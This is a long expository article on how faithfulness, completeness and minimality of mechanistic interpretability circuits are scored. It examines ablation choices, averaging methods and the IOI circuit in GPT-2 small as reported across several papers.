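# How complete a mechanistic explanation of model behavior must be before it is accepted

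## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it is scored

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network's behavior is an account of which internal parts produce that behavior and how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that seeks these explanations, rarely account for everything a network does on a task. They name a small set of parts, describe what those parts do, and report a score for how much of the behavior the set reproduces. There is no agreed threshold for how high the score must be before anyone should rely on the explanation, and the right threshold depends on what the score measures.

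### Transformers, circuits and features

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. A series of layers updates this list. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore describes the stream at any layer as the input plus everything that earlier parts have added to it, leaving aside a rescaling step. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can speak of one part's contribution to it. After the last layer, a final matrix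 turns the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. The claim covers a family of similar sentences. Other researchers trace the computation behind a single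 prompt and make claims only about that prompt.

A single attention head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use features as the units of explanation instead. A feature is a direction in activation space (the space of values that a part of the model can output) meant to stand for one interpretable concept. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", which might activate features for "animal" and "pet". To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus an error term for whatever the dictionary misses.

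*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) built circuits out of such features for subject-verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The features' advantage may come partly from the choice of neurons for the comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) used the neurons inside the MLP, before its output projection, and a better selection method. It needed only about 200 neurons for a near-perfect score on the same kind of task in a much larger model. The number of parts in an explanation therefore depends on the unit chosen.

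### Ablation

To learn what a part contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its activation with an uninformative value and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Three replacement values are common.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it and suspected this was because 0 is an arbitrary value, while later parts of the model may depend on the average activation as a constant offset. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever stays constant. For their circuit, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every sentence in the original set repeats a name, and an average over that set would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. Resample ablation uses the activation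 from a different prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the choice among such procedures can change a circuit's score considerably.

To test whether a circuit suffices on its own, researchers ablate the rest of the model, usually with some exceptions. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact, although the model fails at the task when they remove all the MLPs after the first layer. Marks and colleagues started measuring at layer 2 because the earliest components respond to particular tokens, so they did not expect those components to carry over to new sentences. Such tests therefore show that a circuit suffices together with whatever components the researchers left intact.

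### From a behavior to a score

Researchers must express the behavior as a number, usually called the metric. The most common metric is the logit difference, the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer. On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e to the power 3.56).

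The logit difference ignores every other token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes all of them in. If P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t and Q(t) the probability that the circuit gives it, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over the whole vocabulary.

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) replaced it with a related measure that runs from 0 to 1, to compare circuits across tasks.

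Logit difference and KL divergence can disagree. Suppose a circuit doubles the probability of "the" after "gave a drink to" but leaves "Mary" and "John" in their original ratio. The circuit matches the full model's logit difference exactly, but its KL divergence from the model is above zero. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) argues against using KL divergence here, because a circuit for one task has to preserve only that task and changes elsewhere should not count against it. This argument is persuasive when the claim is about the choice between two names, but less so when the claim is about what the model will write, because the model might write "the".

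With a metric m in hand, nearly every score in this literature takes the same shape. Researchers measure m three times: for the full model M, for the model with everything ablated (written ∅), and for the model reduced to the explanation C. They then report

score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. The score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80, and researchers would say the circuit recovers 80 percent of the behavior. Now suppose the ablation had left some useful information behind, so that the fully ablated model reached 2.0 while the circuit stayed at 3.3. The score falls to (3.3 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65, although the circuit performs as well as before.

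Marks and colleagues use this formula with mean ablation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses it with the model's performance on a corrupted version of the prompt as the lower baseline. Using the model's prediction loss as m gives the fraction of loss recovered, the usual score for sparse autoencoders. Wang and colleagues subtracted no baseline. Their circuit fell 0.46, or 13 percent, short of the full model's 3.56, which is the source of the often-quoted 87 percent. Without a baseline, the circuit in the example above would score 3.3 / 4.0, or about 83 percent, compared with 80 percent under the normalized formula.

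The best score is 1, but scores can exceed 1 or fall below 0. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for sentences that readers tend to misparse at first. One circuit scored 0.20. Another scored 3.48, because its preference between the two continuations was more than three times as strong as the full model's. Scores above 1 can arise when the ablated parts of the model include some that weaken the behavior. In GPT-2 small, for example, two heads lower the logit of the correct name, and the logit difference rose sharply when Wang and colleagues cut the direct path from those heads to the output.

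### Four claims behind one number

A reader who meets the figure "87 percent" may take it to support any of four claims.

The modest claim is that the named parts are sufficient, meaning that the behavior survives when the rest of the model is ablated. The normalized score tests this directly, but it provides little evidence about whether the parts are necessary. Wang and colleagues show why with a toy model that has two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can do the task alone. One circuit gets a perfect score by itself, yet ablating it changes nothing because the other still does the task. To test necessity, researchers ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and check whether the behavior collapses. They can also test each part separately, since a circuit that the model needs as a whole may still contain parts it doesn't need.

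A stronger claim is that nothing outside the circuit matters. In GPT-2 small, two heads lower the model's score for the correct name. A circuit that omits them could still do the task, and ablating that circuit could still destroy the model's performance, so it might pass as both sufficient and necessary. But it would misrepresent how confident the model is. To expose such omissions, researchers can ablate the same components in the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still behave alike.

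The remaining claim is that the verbal description is right, meaning that the Name Mover Heads do move names. None of the scores above depends on this. Swapping the labels of the Name Mover Heads and the duplicate-detecting heads would leave the circuit's score at 87 percent. Wang and colleagues tested the label separately by measuring how often a head, when made to attend to a name, put that name among its top five outputs. The rate was over 95 percent for the Name Mover Heads and less than 20 percent for an average head. That is good evidence for the label, but some published labels have less support. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in another model that earlier work had called a "previous-token head". On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time.

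Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, describe this as a gap between localizing a circuit and explaining it. They note that existing benchmarks grade localization, while tests of explanation are scarce. Barez and colleagues propose testing an explanation by measuring how much better people predict a model's behavior on new inputs with it than without it, but they note that studies with human subjects are slow, expensive and subjective. So the claim most readers care about, the explanation in words, usually rests on the authors' judgment and a few supporting experiments.

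### The word "completeness"

At least four different quantities are called completeness. Wang and colleagues introduced the term for a test that removes the same subset K of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model, then compares what is left. The difference, called the incompleteness score below, should be small for every K.

The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, and a small sample of them can mislead. Many later papers therefore ablate the whole circuit once and measure how much of the behavior survives. Marks and colleagues do this, as do Arora and colleagues, for whom a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a "completeness" of 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls the same kind of test "Necessity (completeness)", and "necessity" is the more accurate word. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also removes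 the circuit once but reports the divergence from the full model, so a higher number is better. Below, "circuit-removed score" means the amount of behavior that survives, so values near zero are good, and "faithfulness" means how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model.

Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of a behavior that an explanation accounts for, and they count the fraction of loss recovered as a measure of it. Arora and colleagues also use the word to mean that an attribution method keeps the total credit shared among a model's parts the same from layer to layer. A "completeness" of 0.9 is an excellent result in Barez and colleagues' sense, but in Marks and colleagues' sense it means that the model does nine tenths of the job without the circuit.

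### Why anyone wants a cut-off

Before someone edits a model based on a mechanistic explanation, they have to decide that the circuit and the labels on its features are good enough to act on. For example, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, and the classifier learned mostly gender. A person then read through the features in its circuit, judged which ones were unrelated to profession, and ablated them. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while accuracy for gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance.

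One person can make that decision for one classifier, but the same paper also describes a pipeline that found thousands of circuits without human supervision. Agents built on language models now also write the verbal descriptions, designing and running experiments on each component. Haklay and colleagues warn that evaluation has to keep up with both the volume and the complexity of what such systems produce. Nobody will read thousands of circuits as carefully as Wang and colleagues read one, so the obvious substitute is a score with a pass mark.

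Existing practice offers little guidance on where to set the threshold for acceptance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* looked for circuits that recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues wanted few enough nodes to label by hand, so they based a case study on a circuit with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, and still inferred an algorithm from it. Barez and colleagues, whose framework covers five dimensions of evaluation, concede that thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration.

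## Faithfulness and its dependence on the ablation method

A threshold for faithfulness makes sense only if the score depends mostly on the circuit. But much of the score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, which prompts they average over and how they turn the results into a percentage. The IOI circuit is the clearest example, because two groups have measured its faithfulness closely and reached very different scores.

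### How the IOI circuit came to score 87 percent

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The correct name's probability averaged only 49 percent because the model also gives probability to words other than the two names.

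Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of attention heads at particular token positions. A Name Mover Head, for example, belongs to the circuit only at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The 26 heads therefore cover 1.1 percent of all combinations of head and position. The researchers ablated all the other combinations, including the circuit's heads at other positions.

Wang and colleagues took the replacement values from the sentences with three unrelated names. They averaged each head's output separately for each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Averaging across templates would have obscured information about the grammar as well as the names.

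With these averages in place of the ablated outputs, the average logit difference on the original sentences fell to 3.10, which is 87 percent of 3.56.

### Measuring the same circuit again

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the measurement in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They noticed that the circuit Wang and colleagues tested differed from the one they had drawn. The drawn circuit is a graph that leaves out many possible arrows between heads, but the test removed only the heads outside the graph and kept every connection between the rest. For example, the graph has no arrow from the previous-token heads to the Name Mover Heads, but in the test the output of the previous-token heads still reached the Name Mover Heads.

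To test the graph as drawn, researchers ablate edges instead of nodes. Each head then receives normal input from the heads with an arrow to it and averaged input from all the others. Under this test, the circuit's logit difference in favor of the correct name averaged close to 150 percent of the full model's. The connections left out of the published graph apparently reduce this difference on balance.

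Scores for individual prompts also varied very widely around the averages. Some were over 10,000 percent, and few were close to 100. Scores also depended on the order of the names, with sentences that begin "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" scoring systematically higher than sentences that name Mary first.

The number of prompts used to compute the replacement values also changed the result. The score rose as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts, and it matched the 87 percent at about four. They suspect that an average over so few sentences still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model toward particular wrong answers, while a larger average removes the information. They suggest that the small sample could have come from a flaw in the code. The public code for the IOI task divides the number of prompts a user requests for the average among the templates,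 so a request for 60 prompts would leave four for each of the 15 templates. Wang and colleagues used a different codebase for their experiments, so Miller and colleagues can only guess that it had the same flaw, which would have lowered the circuit's score.

Other circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation method. Heimersheim and Janiak described a circuit that a small attention-only transformer uses to fill in argument names in Python docstrings. The circuit consists of connections at specific token positions, but they also tested it by ablating heads. The correct answer then had the highest logit 58 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the full model. Miller and colleagues got a very different result when they ablated connections, and the score dropped sharply when they also distinguished between token positions. The scores for ablating connections rose sharply when they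 used mean activations instead of resampled ones.

Miller and colleagues' last case is a circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B for identifying which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Nanda and colleagues had used mean ablation, but when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with ones from other prompts instead, accuracy fell to zero, which is worse than guessing. Mean ablation removes the information about the athlete, so the ablated model still has a one-in-three chance of being right. An activation from a prompt about a different athlete carries information about a different sport, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

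Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where the model recalls the sport and did not claim to have the full circuit, so the zero does not refute them. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both kinds of replacement, which is good evidence that they found the right place. Someone who saw only the zero would have concluded that they had not.

### A ratio of averages and an average of ratios

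Researchers can fix every detail of the ablation and still get two different faithfulness percentages from the same data, depending on how they average. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences of the circuit and of the full model separately, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues consider it more natural to divide for each prompt and then average the ratios.

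Take two prompts. The full model has logit differences of 4 and 1, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Then

ratio of averages = (3 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 100 percent,

average of ratios = (3/4 + 2/1) / 2 = (75 percent + 200 percent) / 2 = 137.5 percent.

On one prompt, the circuit's preference is a quarter weaker than the model's, and on the other it is twice as strong. These errors cancel in the ratio of averages, so a circuit can get a perfect score without matching the model on any individual prompt.

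The average of ratios has a different weakness, because it can depend mostly on prompts where the full model has hardly any preference to explain. If the full model has a difference of only 0.02 on one prompt and the circuit has a difference of 2, that prompt scores 10,000 percent. Averaging it with 99 prompts that each score 100 percent gives 199 percent.

Both formulas can give misleading scores when the model is wrong on some prompts. In an extreme example from Miller and colleagues, the full model's logit difference is always 1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers, so its average is one billionth. A circuit with a difference of 1 on every prompt then has a ratio of averages of one billion, while its average of ratios stays between −1 and 1. Milder versions of this problem arise with real data. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the correct name ("Mary had a good day"),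 the model's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name on 23.4 percent of the prompts. For those prompts, the average of ratios would involve dividing by a negative number.

Averaging the absolute errors prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling. In the example with two prompts, the circuit is off by 1 on each prompt and the average preference is 2.5, so the average error is 40 percent of the average preference. Plotting the score for each prompt would be even better, because it would also show whether the circuit fails on a particular kind of sentence.

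### Scores far above 1 and close to 0

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* describes the circuits for garden-path sentences mentioned earlier. In "After the politician signed the bill was", for example, the reader first takes "the bill" as what the politician signed, and then has to reinterpret the sentence. The circuit for sentences of this type in Pythia-70M contains 65 features and scored 3.48, while the circuit for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song was" contains 155 features and scored 0.20.

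The paper attributes the score of 3.48 to missing features that counteract the circuit's preference, much as two heads in GPT-2 small counteract the preference for the correct name. When the researchers tested this by lowering the threshold for including a feature, the score moved slowly toward 1, with some reversals. Reaching 1 took many hundreds of features.

Their scoring method may also have contributed. They used an average of ratios, and the dataset had only 24 sentences of each type, so a few sentences where Pythia-70M gave the two answers nearly equal probability could have raised the score a great deal. They also chose the features by their effect on the difference between two probabilities but scored the circuit on the difference between two logits, and a feature can affect one more than the other.

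Scores near zero usually mean that the circuit contains too little of the mechanism. In Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, the circuit for guitarist-type sentences scored 0.07 with 179 features, and the circuit for politician-type sentences scored 0.23 with 182. The researchers estimate that a score close to 1 would take thousands of features, which is more than anyone could label by hand. Even the score of 0.07 was helped by their decision to leave all the features in layers 0 to 2 intact.

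Such a circuit can still be useful despite a low score. Turning selected features in Pythia-70M up or down reversed the model's preferred parse, as the researchers had predicted, while changing random features did not. The result held on a benchmark with nearly 8,000 sentences of each type. This supports the claim that the selected features influence the parse, but not that the researchers found the whole mechanism.

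Some researchers build a penalty for overshooting into the score. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied how Pythia-410M's preference between two answers shifts when a prompt contains more of one symbol and less of another. Let Δ be the size of that shift in the intact model and Γ the shift they get by replacing the outputs of a few selected heads with averages from the opposite condition. Their score is

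1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|.

The score equals 1 only when Γ matches Δ. A set of heads that produced 3.48 times the original shift would score 1 − 2.48 = −1.48, far below the 0.07 scored by a set that produced 0.07 times the shift. Under the usual formula, the first set would look very successful to anyone who assumes that higher is better.

The penalty doesn't remove the problem of small denominators. Li and colleagues measured a shift of 0.239 when all the symbols of one kind came first, and 3.184 when the order was random. An error of 0.1 would lower the score by 0.42 in the first case and by 0.03 in the second. The bound they prove on the score's error also grows as this shift shrinks. A fixed pass mark for a normalized score therefore allows less absolute error for weak behaviors than for strong ones.

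### A reference value that erases the score

In the cases so far, changing the ablation method changed the score but usually left something to measure, whereas Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a reference value that left nothing to measure. They studied how Qwen3-4B learns to label sentences from examples in the prompt. For instance, the model sees a dozen sentences labeled "foo" or "bar" and has to label one more. Gao and Gao scored the model by the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 1 nat means the model gives the correct label about 2.7 times as much probability as the other.

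They kept 67 named heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head at the last position in the prompt. Everything at earlier positions ran as usual, so the test covers how the model reads out the answer but not how it stored the examples.

Gao and Gao first replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text. The margin fell below zero, and it fell just as far when they kept 67 random heads or none. The averages over ordinary text were 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as averages over the task prompts were. Gao and Gao think that replacing a thousand heads' outputs with such distant values put the last layers in a state that had never occurred before, where it no longer matters which heads are kept.

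They then took the replacement values from other prompts for the same task with the same pair of labels. By this point they had added 12 heads to the circuit, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The margins in the second row follow from the changes that Gao and Gao report.

| Replacement value | Labels | Full model | Named heads | Random heads | No heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
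| Average over ordinary text | rare words | 1.13 | −0.79 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| Activations from matched prompts | rare words | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Average over ordinary text | symbols | 0.55 | −0.88 | −0.79 | −0.81 |
| Activations from matched prompts | symbols | 0.55 | 0.27 | −0.10 | −0.14 |

With matched prompts, the named heads clearly beat the random ones, but the percentages still depend on the baseline. Dividing the named heads' margin by the full model's gives 59 percent for rare-word labels and 49 percent for symbol labels. Using the margin with no heads as the lower baseline gives 51 percent for rare-word labels and 59 percent for symbol labels, so symbol labels now score higher.

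Matching the prompts is also easy to get wrong. Gao and Gao had stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and in their first version they took the replacement activations from the next prompt in the file. For the symbol labels, that prompt contained the same sentences with another pair of invented labels. The replaced heads therefore still held information about each sentence's class, and the circuit's margin was 0.49 nats above the full model's, or about 190 percent of it. After they corrected the mistake, the same circuit's margin was 0.28 nats below the full model's, or about 50 percent of it.

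The same mistake had the opposite effect on another set of prompts, whose labels were ordinary words such as "animal" and "food". In that set, the next prompt swapped the two labels, so the replaced heads held evidence for the wrong answer. Researchers therefore can't correct for such an error by assuming it always makes a circuit look better.

Gao and Gao later enlarged the circuit to 189 heads. With matched prompts, it exceeded the full model's margin by 0.89 nats for symbols and 1.26 for rare words, because the heads it still leaves out mostly suppress the answer. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The circuit is enough to do the task, but Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as closeness to the full model. By that definition, the smaller circuit was more faithful on the symbol labels, with an error of 0.28 compared with 0.89 for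 the larger one.

### Logit difference, KL divergence and accuracy

A circuit can nearly match the full model's average logit difference and still fail at the task. Suppose a circuit has logit differences of 8, 8, −1 and −1 on four IOI sentences. The average is 3.5, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 3.56, but the circuit picks the wrong name on two of the four sentences.

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) criticize the metric because outliers can distort the average in this way. They also object that raw logits don't reflect how people use language models, since the model first converts logits into probabilities. This second objection is weaker, because a token's log probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token. The difference between two names is therefore the same in log probabilities as in logits.

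Yu and colleagues propose measuring faithfulness by accuracy on the task, which they call functional faithfulness. They set everything outside the circuit to zero, because they regard zero ablation as the strictest test. They used this test on ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues that builds a circuit by working back from the output and keeping the connections whose replacement changes the result most. ACDC's circuit for the IOI task kept 2.45 percent of the connections and was right 51.6 percent of the time, which is about chance. Yu and colleagues' own algorithm found a circuit that kept 2.97 percent of the connections and was always right.

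This result doesn't quite support their conclusion that the well-known IOI circuit is not faithful. The 51.6 percent belongs to a circuit that ACDC found, while Wang and colleagues tested 26 particular heads with all the MLPs intact. ACDC also chose its connections by swapping in activations from other prompts, which doesn't favor connections that only matter once everything else is zero. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, trained its circuit under zero ablation. The comparison does show that a circuit found with one kind of ablation can fail completely under another.

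Yu and colleagues also defend zero ablation by comparing the activations passing along each connection before and after replacement. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. On the IOI task, the similarity was 0.943 for means and 0.996 for activations from a related prompt, but only 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. They infer, correctly, that the usual replacements leave most of the original information in place. But two sentences that differ only in their names have nearly everything in common, and the small remaining difference may be exactly what identifies the names. Wang and colleagues kept the shared context on purpose, so the measurement counts against them only if they claim that the circuit can do the task without it.

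KL divergence doesn't settle such disputes, because it can rank circuits differently from accuracy even when Yu and colleagues compute it only over the candidate answers. On the IOI task, one of their comparison methods had a divergence of 0.0438 and an accuracy of 98.4 percent, while another had a worse divergence of 0.0502 but a better accuracy of 99.2 percent. Divergences are hardly comparable between tasks. A circuit for factual questions had a divergence of 0.0500 and an accuracy of 0.1 percent, while one for grammatical agreement had a divergence of 0.1132 and an accuracy of 95.7 percent, so any fixed threshold that accepted the second circuit would also accept the first.

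Accuracy discards information too. A circuit that only slightly prefers the right name on every sentence scores 100 percent, the same as one that reproduces the model's full confidence. More seriously, accuracy measures success at the task, while faithfulness is supposed to measure resemblance to the model. On Wang and colleagues' prompts with the extra mention of Mary, a circuit that always chose Mary would have perfect accuracy but would disagree with GPT-2 small on the 23.4 percent of prompts that the model gets wrong. An explanation of the model should reproduce those mistakes. A simple remedy is to count how often the circuit and the full model give the same answer. Yu and colleagues come close to this in training, where they use the model's own answers as the target, but they report accuracy on the task.

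For a claim about the choice between two names, measuring both agreement with the model's answers and the average error in logit difference would catch most of these failures.

### Whether the ablation defines the question

Miller and colleagues conclude from their measurements that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until someone specifies the ablation, because the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation removes everything a head contributes, including any signal that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name. Mean ablation over sentences with random names preserves that signal, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. If Miller and colleagues are right, Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues don't contradict each other, because they studied different tasks.

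The best evidence for this view comes from tiny transformers that researchers compile from a known program, so every part's function is known. Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms on two such models and reported fairly weak results. They defined the correct circuit as the connections needed for full performance under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched by substituting activations from other inputs. Some of the information the program needs is the same in every input, so this substitution doesn't remove it, and the algorithms could drop the connections that carry it without changing the output. Two of the algorithms also removed nodes, although the correct circuit was defined as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation as the search and made all the algorithms work on connections, all three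 found it perfectly.

This reply resolves some of the disagreements above. A circuit drawn as a graph of connections is a claim about connections, so ablating edges is the right test, and the score of about 150 percent is the relevant one for the IOI graph. The 87 percent score applies to a looser claim, that 26 heads suffice when they can all communicate freely and the MLPs are intact.

Other disagreements have nothing to do with the question being asked. In a study of how GPT-2 small chooses a name, replacing the ablated heads' outputs with an average over only four sentences introduces estimation error, which a larger sample would reduce. Gao and Gao's mistake with the next prompt in the file was also an error, and they treated it as one. If the task were defined by its ablation, both errors would wrongly count as separate tasks worth studying.

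Choosing between means and activations from other prompts is harder, and Miller and colleagues admit that often neither is clearly correct. An average over many names corresponds to no actual name, and the later layers may never have received such a value in normal use. An activation from one other prompt is realistic, but it pushes the network toward a particular wrong answer, as with the athletes. Researchers could run the circuit with activations from many different prompts and average the outputs, which should cancel the push toward any one answer. This takes many more runs, and it isn't the same as averaging the activations first, because the network is not linear.

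The choice of ablation method can also change which of two explanations looks better. Li and colleagues tested each set of heads both by setting the heads' outputs to zero and by replacing them with averages from the opposite condition. In three of the four symbol orders they studied, the heads found by their method scored 0.083 to 0.111 higher than those found by a simpler method when outputs were replaced with averages, but 0.018 to 0.049 lower when outputs were set to zero. They report both results and don't claim that the selected heads could perform the task without the rest of the model.

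Stating the ablation method is not enough if the test can't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. Gao and Gao could have fully described their averages over ordinary text, and the score would still have been useless. They discovered this only because they also tested random heads. Li and colleagues also compared their selected heads with random heads from the same layers. Zeroing the selected heads removed 66 to 92 percent of the shift under study, depending on the order of the symbols, while zeroing the random ones removed 2 to 7 percent. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell from a faithfulness score whether any other set of heads would have done equally well.

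Letting every ablation define its own task is also risky, because a researcher whose circuit fails one test can switch to another and claim that it was the intended test all along. Choosing the method before looking at the scores prevents this, and the intended use of the explanation often determines the choice. Someone who plans to delete a feature by setting it to zero needs to know what the model does when the feature is zero. Predicting how the model will behave on new prompts requires an explanation that holds under realistic activations, not only with averages from one set of templates.

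## Completeness and minimality

A well-chosen ablation method makes a faithfulness score more informative, but the score still can't show whether a circuit leaves out part of the mechanism. A circuit can match the full model on every prompt even when half of the mechanism lies outside it. Completeness tests check for such omissions, and minimality tests check for parts of the circuit that contribute nothing to the behavior.

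### Two circuits and an OR

In the toy model M that Wang and colleagues use, two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, feed an OR operation. The circuits share no parts, and each fails if any one of its parts is missing. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when at least one circuit works and 0 when neither does. C₁ alone then has the same logit difference as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful even though it leaves out C₂.

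The omission becomes visible when researchers damage the circuit and the model in the same way. Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the parts in X run normally, let K be a set of parts taken from the circuit C, and let C \ K be what remains of C without them. Then

incompleteness score = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|.

If the circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, this gives

|F(∅) − F(C₂)| = |0 − 4| = 4,

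which is as large as the whole behavior. If K is empty, the score is |F(C₁) − F(M)| = 0, which is the ordinary test of faithfulness. A complete circuit has to keep the score small for every K, and in this toy model only a circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂ does.

Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce two perfectly redundant modules. They expect more redundancy when researchers look at only a small part of what a model was trained on, as nearly all circuit research does.

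### The backup heads

Replacing the direct contribution of any one of the IOI circuit's three Name Mover Heads to the output caused a large drop in the logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once and let the later heads respond, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the output again with the three Name Mover Heads removed and found that other heads had taken over their role. It added eight of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads, using an arbitrary cut-off that included every head outside the other groups whose effect exceeded 2 percent. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary Name Mover Heads. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors the repeated name, and one attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers its score. With the three heads removed, one of the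 two heads that normally suppress the correct name also began to support it.

Wang and colleagues suspect, though they didn't test it, that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors models that still work without them.

To check whether anything else was missing, they computed the incompleteness score with K set to ten random subsets of the circuit, to each whole class of heads, and to sets built one head at a time by greedy search. The random subsets and the classes all gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found a K whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart in logit difference, which is 87 percent of the full model's 3.56. The circuit's faithfulness is also 87 percent, but this is a coincidence, and a higher incompleteness score is worse.

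The search may even have understated the problem. Wang and colleagues describe it as maximizing the incompleteness score, but the algorithm in their appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own logit difference, without using the full model. If they ran it as printed, a search that maximized the score directly could have found sets with higher scores. The sets they did find mix heads with different jobs, so Wang and colleagues could not say what their circuit lacked. One set contains two Name Mover Heads, two Induction Heads (which help detect the repeated name) and a head that attends to the previous token.

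"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a naive circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the two suppressing heads and a few others. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, yet its logit difference is only 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. By faithfulness alone, the naive circuit is better. Random and class-based knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete, because the model kept working after knockouts that broke the circuit. Under the greedy search, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

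The easier tests ranked the circuits correctly, but both circuits failed the hardest one. A threshold on the worst score found would have rejected both the most carefully studied circuit in the field and a version that was plainly missing parts. A threshold on the average over random knockouts would have separated them, but accepted a circuit with a known failure of 3.09.

### Removing the whole circuit

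Nobody can test every subset of a circuit of realistic size. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on a set of prompts. A circuit of 200 neurons has about 10⁶⁰ subsets. Sampling can refute completeness by finding one subset K that fails, but can't establish it, because an untested subset might fail.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, suggest settling for sufficiency and necessity instead of completeness. Every complete circuit meets these two requirements, but an incomplete circuit can meet them too.

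The two usual tests, faithfulness and the circuit-removed score, are much weaker than the full completeness test because they cover only two of the 67 million possible choices of K for the IOI circuit. Setting K to the empty set in the incompleteness score gives the faithfulness test. Setting K to the whole circuit gives |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|, which compares the fully ablated model with the model that has lost only the circuit. Dividing this gap by F(M) − F(∅) gives the circuit-removed score, apart from the sign.

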